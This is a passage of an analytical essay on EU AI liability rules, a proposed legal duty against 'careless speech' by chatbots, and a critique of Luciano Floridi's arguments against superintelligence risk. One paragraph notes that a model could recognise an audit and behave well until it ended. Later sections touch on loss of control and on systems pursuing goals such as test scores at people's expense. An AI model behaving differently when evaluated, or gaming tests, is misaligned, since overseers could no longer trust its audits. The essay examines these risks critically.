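People may be harmed if the checks fail, and when Wachter wrote her essay, the EU was working on two directives about compensating them. The revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so a job applicant rejected because of a faulty program would get nothing under it. Claimants generally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, although courts can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence.

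The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue for a wider range of harms, including some violations of fundamental rights. But those rights mostly bind governments, and the directive excluded decisions in which a human took part, so Wachter thought a company could escape liability by giving somebody a token role. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, had already called the EU's approach "half-hearted". Both wanted stronger rules, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims of other AI harms have to rely on national law, data protection law and discrimination law.

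The AI Act's main duties have also slipped. The amendment of July 2026 gave providers 16 more months for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 12 more for AI in products that already need safety checks. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
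| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

Officials gave late standards as one reason for the delay, so relying on standards bodies, which Wachter criticised as undemocratic, has also proved slow. The hiring firm can sell its program without any conformity assessment until December 2027.

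### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

A chatbot can mislead millions of people without making a decision about any of them. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call one form of this "careless speech". The term covers answers to factual questions that a reasonable user would take as true, but that contain errors, omit vital context, rely on one school of thought, hide uncertainty, or have missing or misleading references. In one of their examples, Microsoft's Bing explained why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never had been and the news article it cited didn't report an indictment.

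The researchers worry more about small mistakes that only an expert would notice than about obvious blunders. A student who asks about the history of philosophy and hears only about Western thinkers may never realise what is missing. If millions of people get similar answers, and developers train new models on text that older models wrote, minority views and unusual knowledge could gradually disappear. The researchers concede that these harms are hard to measure, so their case depends more on plausible reasoning than on evidence of damage.

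European law imposes limited duties to tell the truth. For example, advertisers mustn't mislead consumers and journalists have to act in good faith, but Wachter and colleagues found no general duty that would cover chatbots. The most promising precedent they found is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They propose a new duty for providers of general-purpose language models, and of commercial products based on them, to minimise careless speech. According to the University of Oxford (2024), providers would have to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they adjust the models, and build in fact-checking and confidence scores.

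The danger is that somebody has to decide what is true. A government that could fine a company for a careless answer about a war or an election could also punish an accurate answer it disliked. The European Court of Human Rights has declined to act as a judge of historical truth, and in the United States a duty about the content of answers would be very hard to defend under the First Amendment. The authors reply, in effect, that a few companies already decide how chatbots describe the world. Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI* says that they want to avoid "centralized, private control of the truth" by involving the public. But the public can also be wrong, and the authors criticise language models for treating the most common opinion as the truth. A regulator could enforce a duty to show sources, admit uncertainty and publish error rates without ruling on each answer, which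 would avoid most of this problem.

It would also be more practical, because almost every short answer leaves something out, and the authors accept that reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer is careless. They believe that language models will inevitably produce some careless speech, so the law could only require providers to reduce it, and a regulator would then need a good way to measure it. Their examples come from 2023 systems. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes and often search the web before they answer. This weakens their claim that the technology is bound to be careless, but it makes the duty they propose more reasonable, since providers evidently can improve. It may also make the remaining errors harder to spot, because people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

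### What about catastrophic risks?

Although capAI was not designed to prevent catastrophes, it could help with one that began as an ordinary malfunction, such as a fault in a program that controls an electricity grid, because it makes the provider look for failures and plan how to respond. It would do much less about a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the checklist tests how well a system serves its intended purpose. A company might never apply the checklist to a model it uses only for its own research.

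The three-layered audit is better suited to the task. A governance audit could reveal that a developer protects its most dangerous model poorly or that managers ignore warnings from staff. The four suggested model tests don't cover skill at hacking or deception, but Mökander and colleagues meant them as examples, and auditors with that much access could add others. A harder problem is that the model audit happens after initial training, so a dangerous model could do damage inside the company before any auditor saw it. The tests also depend on a model behaving in an audit as it would in use. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well until it was over could pass them all. Continuous monitoring might catch it, but only after release and perhaps after it had done harm.

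The AI Act's recital on systemic risk does mention such dangers, including major accidents, weapons and problems of human control over AI. Wachter objects that developers can test their own models for these risks in private and that authorities hear from them only after a serious incident. The Commission's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 partly addresses this, since developers who sign its safety chapter promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of release. Her objection matters even more for a catastrophe than for the biased decisions she mostly writes about, because a firm can correct a biased hiring program and compensate the applicants, but nobody could do either after an extinction. Liability would also come too late, although the prospect of paying for smaller accidents might make developers more careful. She also recommends outside access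 to models and the power to order a redesign or a ban, which would help against both kinds of harm if regulators could use them before release.

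## Why did Floridi dismiss superintelligence, and how has his case held up?

Floridi has helped design audits that could catch a dangerous AI model. But since 2015 he has argued that the danger people talk about most, a superintelligence that escapes human control, belongs in science fiction. He made the case in four pieces between 2015 and 2022, reusing much of the same material. Several of his criticisms remain sound, but his picture of AI's foreseeable future was out of date within a few years.

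### Good's intelligence explosion

Floridi criticizes an argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made this point.

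"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Suppose a machine has 100 points of ability and its first redesign adds 50. If each later redesign adds half as much as the previous one, the total approaches 200 but never reaches it. If each redesign instead adds 50% to the machine's current ability, the total passes 1,000 at the sixth redesign and keeps growing. Nobody can tell from Good's definition alone which of these would happen.

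### Two churches

In 2014 the philosopher John Searle reviewed Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution* together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He criticised Floridi for believing in "true AI", thinking machines like those in the films *2001* and *Her*. Floridi called this nonsense. In spring 2015 he published *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. The paper describes the debate about true AI as a quarrel between two churches, both mistaken.

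The Church of Singularitarians takes its name from "the singularity", another term for Good's explosion. Its members hold three "dogmas": that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive now have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. The AItheists, among whom Floridi counts Searle, reply that there is nothing to discuss, because AI is only computers shuffling symbols, and that isn't thinking.

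Floridi agrees with the AItheists that machines understand nothing. He thinks they are wrong to conclude that nothing important is happening, because machines still beat people at more and more tasks, and this changes how people live and see themselves. He likes to say that good philosophy is usually "in the boring middle", but on whether to expect a superintelligence, he sides with the AItheists. He expects none, and stops short only of calling it logically impossible.

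He repeated the argument in January 2016 in a Financial Times column, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, and later that year in the magazine Aeon, in *Should we be afraid of AI?* The fullest version is *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). By then he had widened his target, the Singularitarians, to include people who thought superintelligence "at least not impossible". That description covers a cautious person who puts the chance at 2% and, read literally, Floridi himself. It is much harder to show that the cautious person is being silly than to make fun of someone who is sure that the end is near.

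### If superintelligence, then trouble

Floridi agrees that humanity would be in trouble if a superintelligence appeared. He even corrects the physicist Stephen Hawking for saying only that full AI "could" end the human race. But he thinks this conditional warning is pointless, because we'd also be in trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

Floridi is right that a conditional doesn't establish how likely its first half is. But people often act on conditionals once they add a probability. A family buys fire insurance because a fire would ruin them and there is some chance of one. Floridi's comparison with the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse works only if superintelligence, like the Horsemen, has no chance of appearing.

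Floridi also concedes that superintelligence would be dangerous if it were built. Many people who dismiss the risk deny this, saying that a very clever machine would be harmless or easy to switch off. Simeone (2022) points out in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a literary comparison of the two philosophers, that even Bostrom accepts that catastrophe need not be the default outcome. Floridi's confidence therefore rests entirely on his claim that superintelligence won't happen. He seems to know this, since he writes that if such a machine were merely a long way off, "we should panic. Immediately."

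### Teapots and earthquakes

Floridi argues that superintelligence being possible, as a Singularitarian may point out, is no reason to take it seriously, because almost anything is possible. An unknown relative could have just died and left you $10 million. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1952 that nobody could disprove the existence of a china teapot orbiting the sun if it was too small for any telescope to see. That would be no reason to believe in it. A future earthquake in Japan is also only a possibility, but there is plenty of evidence that Japan has earthquakes. Floridi wants evidence of that kind before he takes superintelligence seriously.

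The demand is fair, but the teapot is a bad comparison. Nobody is known to have launched a teapot, and no natural process makes one. Evolution has already produced general intelligence in human brains, and some of the world's richest companies are trying to produce it in machines. They may fail, but their attempt makes success more than a logical possibility, so its likelihood is worth estimating.

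In one survey of AI experts, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Floridi distrusts such forecasts and lists past ones that failed. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years, and Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe the survey in *AI going rogue?* (2026), their review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. They share Floridi's distrust, arguing that precise dates and percentages make speculation look objective.

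They have a point about false precision. But if experts can't predict when human-level AI will arrive, Floridi can't safely predict that it never will. Bostrom argues that refusing to give a probability only hides the uncertainty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

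A colleague once made a similar argument to Floridi, that we should take the singularity seriously because people used to think flying was impossible. Floridi answered that one could argue for immortality in the same way. He was right, since a past surprise doesn't make any particular future surprise likely. But Stuart Russell needs to show only that an expert's confident "never" is weak evidence, and the Rutherford story supports that.

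### Giant turkeys

Floridi writes that when their other arguments fail, Singularitarians bring in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He answers with a joke from The Economist. The average American turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014. If that continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential often slows and stops, tracing an S-shaped curve. He adds that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence, and says that his robot vacuum cleaner may get better at cleaning floors but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

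The S-curve is a good answer to the claim that growth must go on for ever, but it doesn't show where growth will stop. The table shows two quantities that both start at 1 and nearly double each year at first. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 10,000. Each equals L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ), where L is the ceiling and t is the number of years.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
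| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |
| 20 | 100 | 9,906 |

After three years the curves are hard to tell apart, although one will end up about a hundred times higher than the other. AI's abilities may level off too, either below human ability or far above it. Chess programs, for example, kept improving after they surpassed the best human players.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes Floridi's point more carefully. According to Bareis and colleagues' review, Thorstad argues that smaller transistors are getting harder to make, that research is yielding less for the same effort, and that improvements in AI will eventually run into physical limits. He wants extraordinary evidence for an intelligence explosion that would carry machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, because such an event would be extraordinary. This is a serious objection to Good's argument, and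 the review found that almost none of the 81 papers discussed practical conditions such as chips, money or politics. Thorstad's objection is weaker against people who expect machines to overtake humans gradually. It also doesn't fully answer writers such as Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, according to the review, say that advanced AI depends more on a new idea than on hardware.

### Adding zeros

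Floridi's boldest claim is that today's machines have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero". He therefore rejects the worry that machine intelligence is low but growing, arguing that any number of zeros still adds up to zero.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on what intelligence is. Floridi takes intelligence to involve understanding, consciousness and a mental life. If a machine has none of these, further gains of the same kind may never produce them. Bareis and colleagues similarly say it's unclear how consciousness would emerge from better performance alone.

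Bostrom and Stuart Russell define intelligence differently. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Bostrom uses the word for something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. On these definitions, a chess program has a little narrow intelligence, not zero, and a machine that achieves more goals in more situations has more. Floridi cites both books but doesn't argue against either definition, so his sum doesn't answer the two authors he names as having popularised the fear.

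Floridi's argument does answer some other warnings. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers they reviewed define dangerous AI by its mental states. One defines intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of "its own mortality". Such papers need to explain how a program would acquire these states, and according to the review, they tend to assume that it would. But the review also found papers that deal only with what a system can do. One lists planning, persuasion, hacking and science as areas where a dangerous system would probably have to outperform people. An argument about consciousness wouldn't show that machines can't do that.

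### Nobody knows how to build it

Floridi also says that we have "no idea how we might begin to engineer some true AI", partly because we understand so little about our own brains. He argues that current technology isn't even a first step, just as climbing a tree doesn't take you part of the way to the moon, because the journey ends at the top of the tree. He thinks this image comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

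Floridi's image of climbing a tree suits the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and was no use for anything else. It suits language models less well, because the same model can translate a letter, write a program and attempt a proof. Developers have often improved all three abilities at once by training a larger model for longer. They may still reach a limit short of superintelligence, but that limit is much higher than Floridi's image suggests.

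Engineers don't have to understand intelligence to build a machine that does intelligent work. The developers of a language model set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text better, without writing down the rules of French or algebra, and then test the model to find out what it can do. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. Bostrom points out that people once expected a computer to need general intelligence to play chess like a grandmaster, but that a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. His example supports both sides, because it shows that experts can be wrong about which tasks need intelligence and that a machine can succeed without much of it, as Floridi has always said.

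Floridi adds that every computer is a version of the Turing machine, a mathematical model of what a computer can do. He writes that nobody seems able to explain how an intelligent being could emerge from one. But the known limits of Turing machines concern problems that no step-by-step procedure can solve. Those limits would prevent machines from matching people only if people could solve such problems, and Floridi gives no reason to think they can.

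### Is it immoral to worry?

By 2022 Floridi had added a moral objection. He quoted figures that UNICEF and the World Health Organization published in 2019: 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation, and 3 billion lacked basic handwashing facilities. He thinks it is immoral to speculate about "Hollywood scenarios" while people live without these necessities, and calls the fear of superintelligence a preoccupation of rich countries. He considers climate change the biggest existential threat.

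None of this bears on whether superintelligence is likely. A risk can be real even if the people who worry about it are rich, and extinction would also kill the people who lack clean water. The argument would also rule out too much other work. If nobody may work on a less urgent problem until everyone has a toilet, then Floridi shouldn't have spent years on the moral worth of informational objects, and Wachter should stop studying hiring programs.

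Bostrom's best reply is that the most important problem isn't always the best one for one more person to work on. World peace is hugely important, but so many people already work for it that a few more would probably make little difference, while they might do much more for a neglected problem. This reply depends on the neglected problem being real, so the dispute is again about probability. It also depends on how neglected the problem is, and fear of AI catastrophe gets much more attention now than it did in 2014. Whether that reduces attention to present harms is an empirical question.

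Simeone is more sympathetic to Floridi on this point. She borrows the idea of "slow violence" from the environmental writer Rob Nixon, who uses it for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as pollution in poor countries. Newspapers prefer to cover sudden disasters, and Simeone thinks Bostrom's superintelligence, which might take over the world in hours, gets more attention than biased software for the same reason. She reads Floridi as asking people to notice the slower harms.

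She also compares the two men to rival schools of geologists. Gradualists thought slow processes had shaped the Earth and dismissed talk of sudden catastrophes as sensational. Floridi's S-curve belongs to the gradualist tradition. The comparison only partly favors him, because the Earth has had sudden catastrophes too.

Simeone's method can explain why one story spreads faster than another, but it can't show which is true. It also leads her to make Bostrom's case look weaker than it is. She says logical possibility is enough for him, yet she also reports that he cites steady progress and heavy funding in AI, which are reasons to think superintelligence plausible. Her most useful observation may be that both men dislike science fiction in this debate. Bostrom complains about "inane Terminator pictures". Floridi also complains, but he keeps using the Terminator to describe what his opponents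 believe.

### The forecasts and the record

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2015 Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. He wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would take the bet and choose a food they disliked.

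No program won, so Floridi did not have to eat the aubergine. The experts Schmidt had in mind were too optimistic, which supports Floridi's advice not to ask people with money at stake whether their product is about to work.

His claim in the Financial Times that there had been "no progress" on the test was weaker. His evidence was an exchange from the competition. A judge wrote that a car wouldn't go into a parking space because "it was too small", and asked whether "it" meant the car or the space. The winning program replied that it wasn't a walking encyclopaedia. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016) is mostly insults, but it reasonably objects that one silly answer proves very little, and it reports that the program scored 107 out of 120 for the relevance, correctness and clarity of its answers. Language models now answer questions like the judge's easily.

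In 2022 Floridi wrote that the Turing test was a very low bar and that no AI had ever passed it. Three years later Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In their experiment, judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human character, judges took it for the person 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real person. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the person 23% of the time. Floridi had compared the Loebner contestants to ELIZA, so the gap between the two scores is a fair measure of the progress he didn't expect.

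Five minutes is a short test, but Turing used the same length in his prediction. He expected that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly, and so would be fooled at least 30% of the time. Floridi's column described a stricter standard, in which the judge fails to tell the difference 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met both standards, though it did much worse without instructions to play a character.

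Floridi can reply that he always said passing the test was necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, just as someone can pass a driving test and still be an unsafe driver. That is consistent, but he had also called the test a way to check whether AI was getting any closer, and had used the machines' failures as evidence that it wasn't. By that reasoning, passing the test has to be at least weak evidence that true AI is getting closer.

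Floridi made his worst forecast when writing about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting praise for Hitler on Twitter in 2016 after users fed it abuse. Microsoft removed it after 16 hours. Floridi said it had worked no better than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever people spilled on it. In the Aeon essay he called this "the state of AI today". In the 2022 version he added "and for any realistically foreseeable future", and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

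In 2026 AI systems began solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every method for solving a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. Computer scientists had based many other results on it. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that a Claude model had found the core of its method without human input. Euronews reported in *Claude resuelve la hipótesis de Riemann y revoluciona las matemáticas* (2026) that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, in November.

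The results most relevant to Good's argument are about research on AI itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

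Machines are therefore already doing part of the work of building better machines, as Good imagined, though they still failed at more than half of those tasks. The figures don't show an explosion, which would require each improvement in the agents to speed up the next one enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the work. The success rate can double only once more before it gets close to 100%, so this curve will have to flatten. But an S-curve on one test may mean only that the test has become too easy, and OpenAI could then give the agents tasks that take people a week.

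Floridi's most sweeping forecast was that, "to the best of our knowledge", true AI is coming "not now, not never", meaning never. No machine yet surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, so the forecast has not been refuted. But the knowledge behind it has changed a great deal since 2022. Floridi had also laughed at the inventor Ray Kurzweil for predicting true AI by 2029, suggesting that Kurzweil chose the date because it came just after his eightieth birthday. Kurzweil may still be wrong, but his prediction no longer looks absurd.

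### Doing more things better without thinking

Floridi hasn't changed his mind about what machines are. Vilaça and Karasinski (2024) asked him in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence* whether generative AI had altered his view of Singularitarianism, and the conversation emphasised that language models lack real reasoning. In *Luciano Floridi*, a September 2026 interview with ISSNAF, an organisation of Italian scholars in North America, he lists "advanced maths" with sonnets and holiday budgets as things that AI now does "without understanding anything whatsoever". He says his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands only as much as his grandmother's coffee pot.

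Floridi calls this view agency without intelligence. He had written in the 2022 article that machines do more and more things better than people "without thinking", just by processing more data faster and more effectively. If someone wants to call that thinking, he wrote, the disagreement is only about words.

Floridi's point about processing more data has become harder to defend as a full explanation. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Something in the system narrowed the search, which we call insight when a mathematician does it. Floridi can reply that the machine produced the effect of insight without having any, just as a dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what they are.

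No achievement by a machine could refute that reply, because Floridi can add each new one to the list of things machines do without thinking. He complained that Singularitarianism is irrefutable, and the same is true of his own thesis if performance is the only evidence. The thesis could still be true, since it is a claim about what understanding is, and philosophers don't usually settle such claims by testing performance. Evidence from inside a model might help. Suppose researchers found that a model had built an accurate picture of the objects in a proof and was using it to plan the next step. Some philosophers would call this understanding. Floridi might say that understanding also requires consciousness, in which case the finding wouldn't change his mind. He could make his thesis easier to test by saying in advance what evidence would count against it.

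The thesis has a more serious weakness as an argument against superintelligence. If a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without thinking, another might do everything else without thinking, including designing AI systems. Good's argument works just as well if we replace "intelligence" with "ability to complete intellectual tasks", because the machine has to design a better machine but doesn't have to understand what it's doing. Floridi himself observes that machines do more and more things better than people, which is part of the premise. He can still argue, with Thorstad, that progress will slow down before it runs away, but that argument doesn't depend on whether machines think.

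Some of Floridi's criticism stands. Writers who predict conscious machines still have to explain where the consciousness would come from, and nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion must follow once machines can improve themselves. He was also right that machines could transform the world without becoming anything like people.

Floridi is as scornful as ever of apocalyptic predictions. Ten days after Euronews reported the Riemann proof, Instituto Humanitas Unisinos published an interview, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), whose title attributes such predictions to disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. Yet he no longer says that people have nothing to fear. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa* (2026), he describes a "good fear" of AI, which he calls an extremely powerful tool, and says the real worries are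 who controls it, what happens to data and the effect on the environment. If somebody builds a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, his forecast will have failed, but he will still be able to say that the machine understands nothing.

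## Can AI be dangerous if it acts without intelligence?

Floridi argues that machines act without understanding, and he uses this thesis to calm fears of superintelligence. But it could also be a reason to worry, because a machine that can succeed without understanding can presumably do harm without it too. Floridi argued in his early work on artificial agents, long before ChatGPT, that a mindless program can be a source of evil, and he suggested what to do about one.

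### What makes something an agent?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders set three conditions for being an agent, none of which involves thought or feeling. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside stimulus. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules it follows.

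Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction at which someone examines it. Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later chapter that develops the same argument, explains this with Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for legal moves. An operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes the move it stands for. If Menace loses, the operator throws away the beads drawn during the game. Otherwise, the operator puts back two beads for each one drawn after a tie, or four after a win.

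Suppose a box holds two red, two blue and two green beads, so Menace has a one in three chance of playing red. If it plays red and loses, one of the five remaining beads is red, and the chance falls to 20%. If it plays red and wins, five of the nine beads are now red, and the chance rises to 56%. These changes add up over many games until Menace never loses.

| What an observer sees | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? |
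|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many games, the beads and the operator's rules | Yes | Yes | No |

An observer who watches Menace play a single game can't see it learn. One who watches many games sees its play improve, but one who also looks inside the boxes finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. Menace is therefore an agent only at the second of these levels, where the observer sees many games but not the rule. Floridi denies that this makes agency a matter of taste, since some levels suit a given purpose better than others. The second level is the natural one for people who use commercial software, because they usually can't inspect its code.

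Wong (2025) complains that Floridi and many other writers assume that artificial systems can act and don't ask how that is possible. This is a fair criticism of the philosophy, but it matters less for safety, because Menace's opponent loses whether or not we call Menace's moves actions.

### Evil without a mind

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. In his example, a camera records two agents, H and W, one a human being and the other a machine, treating a hospital patient. Both respond to her condition, make flexible decisions and learn from past treatments. In one version of events H kills her, and in another W cures her. Floridi argues that if we can't tell from the recording which is which, we should count both as moral agents.

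Critics may object that a machine has no intentions and deserves no blame. Floridi agrees that it deserves no blame, but he separates responsibility, which requires the right mental states, from accountability, by which he means only being the source of good or evil. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker is the source of a good deed, even though the search is a game to the dog. Many philosophers would call the machine a cause rather than a moral agent, and the dispute is partly about words. But the distinction lets Floridi ask what to do about a harmful program without first settling whether it has a mind.

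Floridi's answer is practical, and someone who fears losing control of AI could agree with all of it. People choose a threshold, and an agent counts as good while its behaviour stays within it. For example, an email filter with a 1% threshold may misplace up to 20 of 2,000 messages. If an agent exceeds its threshold, people can monitor and modify it, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. Floridi even suggested considering agencies to police artificial agents, and regretted that this might sound like science fiction.

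### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In 2020 Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti examined GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. They gave it three tests, on mathematics, meaning and ethics, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't designed it to pass any of them. They dismissed the idea that it was the beginning of general artificial intelligence. The tests are now mainly of historical interest, since later models have solved open problems in mathematics.

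In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) tested ChatGPT. It summarised Dante's *Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student would have. But when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to answer "Laura". He concluded that language models work on the form of a text, not its meaning, and that this makes them brittle.

Floridi still thought ChatGPT was something new. He found critics' comparison of language models to parrots only partly right, because the models combine what they have learned in new ways. OpenAI had also improved ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, in which rewards change how a system behaves, much as the operator's beads change Menace. He described the result as a form of agency never seen before that can learn to do better without being intelligent. He also foresaw language models linking separate AI systems into a "confederated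 AI".

In 2025 Floridi put the thesis in terms of "multiple realisability". A property is multiply realisable if very different things can have it, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch can both keep time. Floridi says agency is such a property. A dog, a company and a program can all be agents without having the same kind of mind, or any mind at all. Moritz Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems that solve problems and "carry significant consequences" without understanding or intention. This version of the thesis doesn't imply that the consequences will be small or good.

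### Enveloping

Floridi explains much of the success of unintelligent machines by "enveloping", which means reshaping an environment so that they can work in it. To make a dishwasher, for example, engineers put a simple machine in a box and left people to load the plates the way it requires, so they didn't have to build a robot that could stand at a sink and recognize a plate. In his 2022 article, Floridi argues that people have been enveloping the whole world by filling it with sensors, devices and data. In such surroundings, he says, memory works better than intelligence for landing an aircraft or finding the fastest way home.

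Enveloping, which means adapting an environment to suit a machine, suggests a limit to what AI can do, because a machine may be useless outside that environment, as a dishwasher is without plumbing and electricity. This limit is probably the best support that the idea of agency without intelligence gives to Floridi's optimism. But the envelope grows whenever someone connects a bank, hospital or power station to a network, because a program can then act effectively there, for good or ill.

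Programs also now need less preparation. Floridi gives the example of two systems that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. AlphaGo used a database of around 30 million moves, while AlphaZero needed only the rules and practice against itself.

Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst things AI might do and more on how people embed it in society. Enveloping shows why the two are hard to study separately, since the damage a system can do depends on what people have connected it to.

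### Why a lack of understanding is little comfort

The main objection to Floridi uses his own thesis:

1. An AI system could cause a catastrophe if it acted effectively enough towards a bad goal.
2. Acting effectively doesn't require understanding, thought or consciousness.
3. Therefore, an AI system's lack of understanding doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

Floridi can hardly reject the second step. He also can't reply that machines have no goals, because *Artificial agents and their moral nature* accepts that artificial agents can show goal-directed behaviour. A goal can also be bad without being malicious. For example, scoring well on a test is a bad goal if the system will harm people to achieve it.

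PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* points out that Stuart Russell, who fears that people will lose control of AI, defines AI in terms of agency, as Floridi does. The two agree on more than their public positions suggest.

The weakest part of the objection is the phrase "effectively enough". To wipe out humanity, a system would have to succeed at many unfamiliar tasks, in places nobody had adapted for machines, while people tried to stop it. Floridi could say that agency without intelligence will fail long before then, but that is another forecast and doesn't follow from his thesis. The objection removes one reason for thinking a catastrophe impossible, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

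### Humanity at large

Floridi's texts suggest he would reply that the danger comes from people. The 2022 article ends with a pun on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, when he writes that the real problem is "H.A.L., humanity at large". People may misuse, overuse or underuse their technology, and they are responsible for designing it well. He wants AI that is kind to the environment, treats people as ends in themselves and supports their freedom.

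This is a convincing account of who should answer for the damage. A company shouldn't escape blame by blaming its program. But assigning responsibility doesn't limit how bad the damage could be, just as holding engineers responsible for a weak dam doesn't make the flood smaller. Misuse is also too narrow a category, because a developer can use a system as intended and still get a result that nobody wanted.

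Floridi's earlier work makes the reply harder to defend. In his chapter on artificial agents, he notes that large teams assemble software from parts of uncertain origin and that programs are becoming more autonomous. He therefore calls it a "rather outdated view" that one can always find a human accountable for what software does. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to him and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Floridi could say that humanity as a whole remains responsible even when no individual does, but that would leave it unclear who should switch the machine off.

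### Two senses of intelligence

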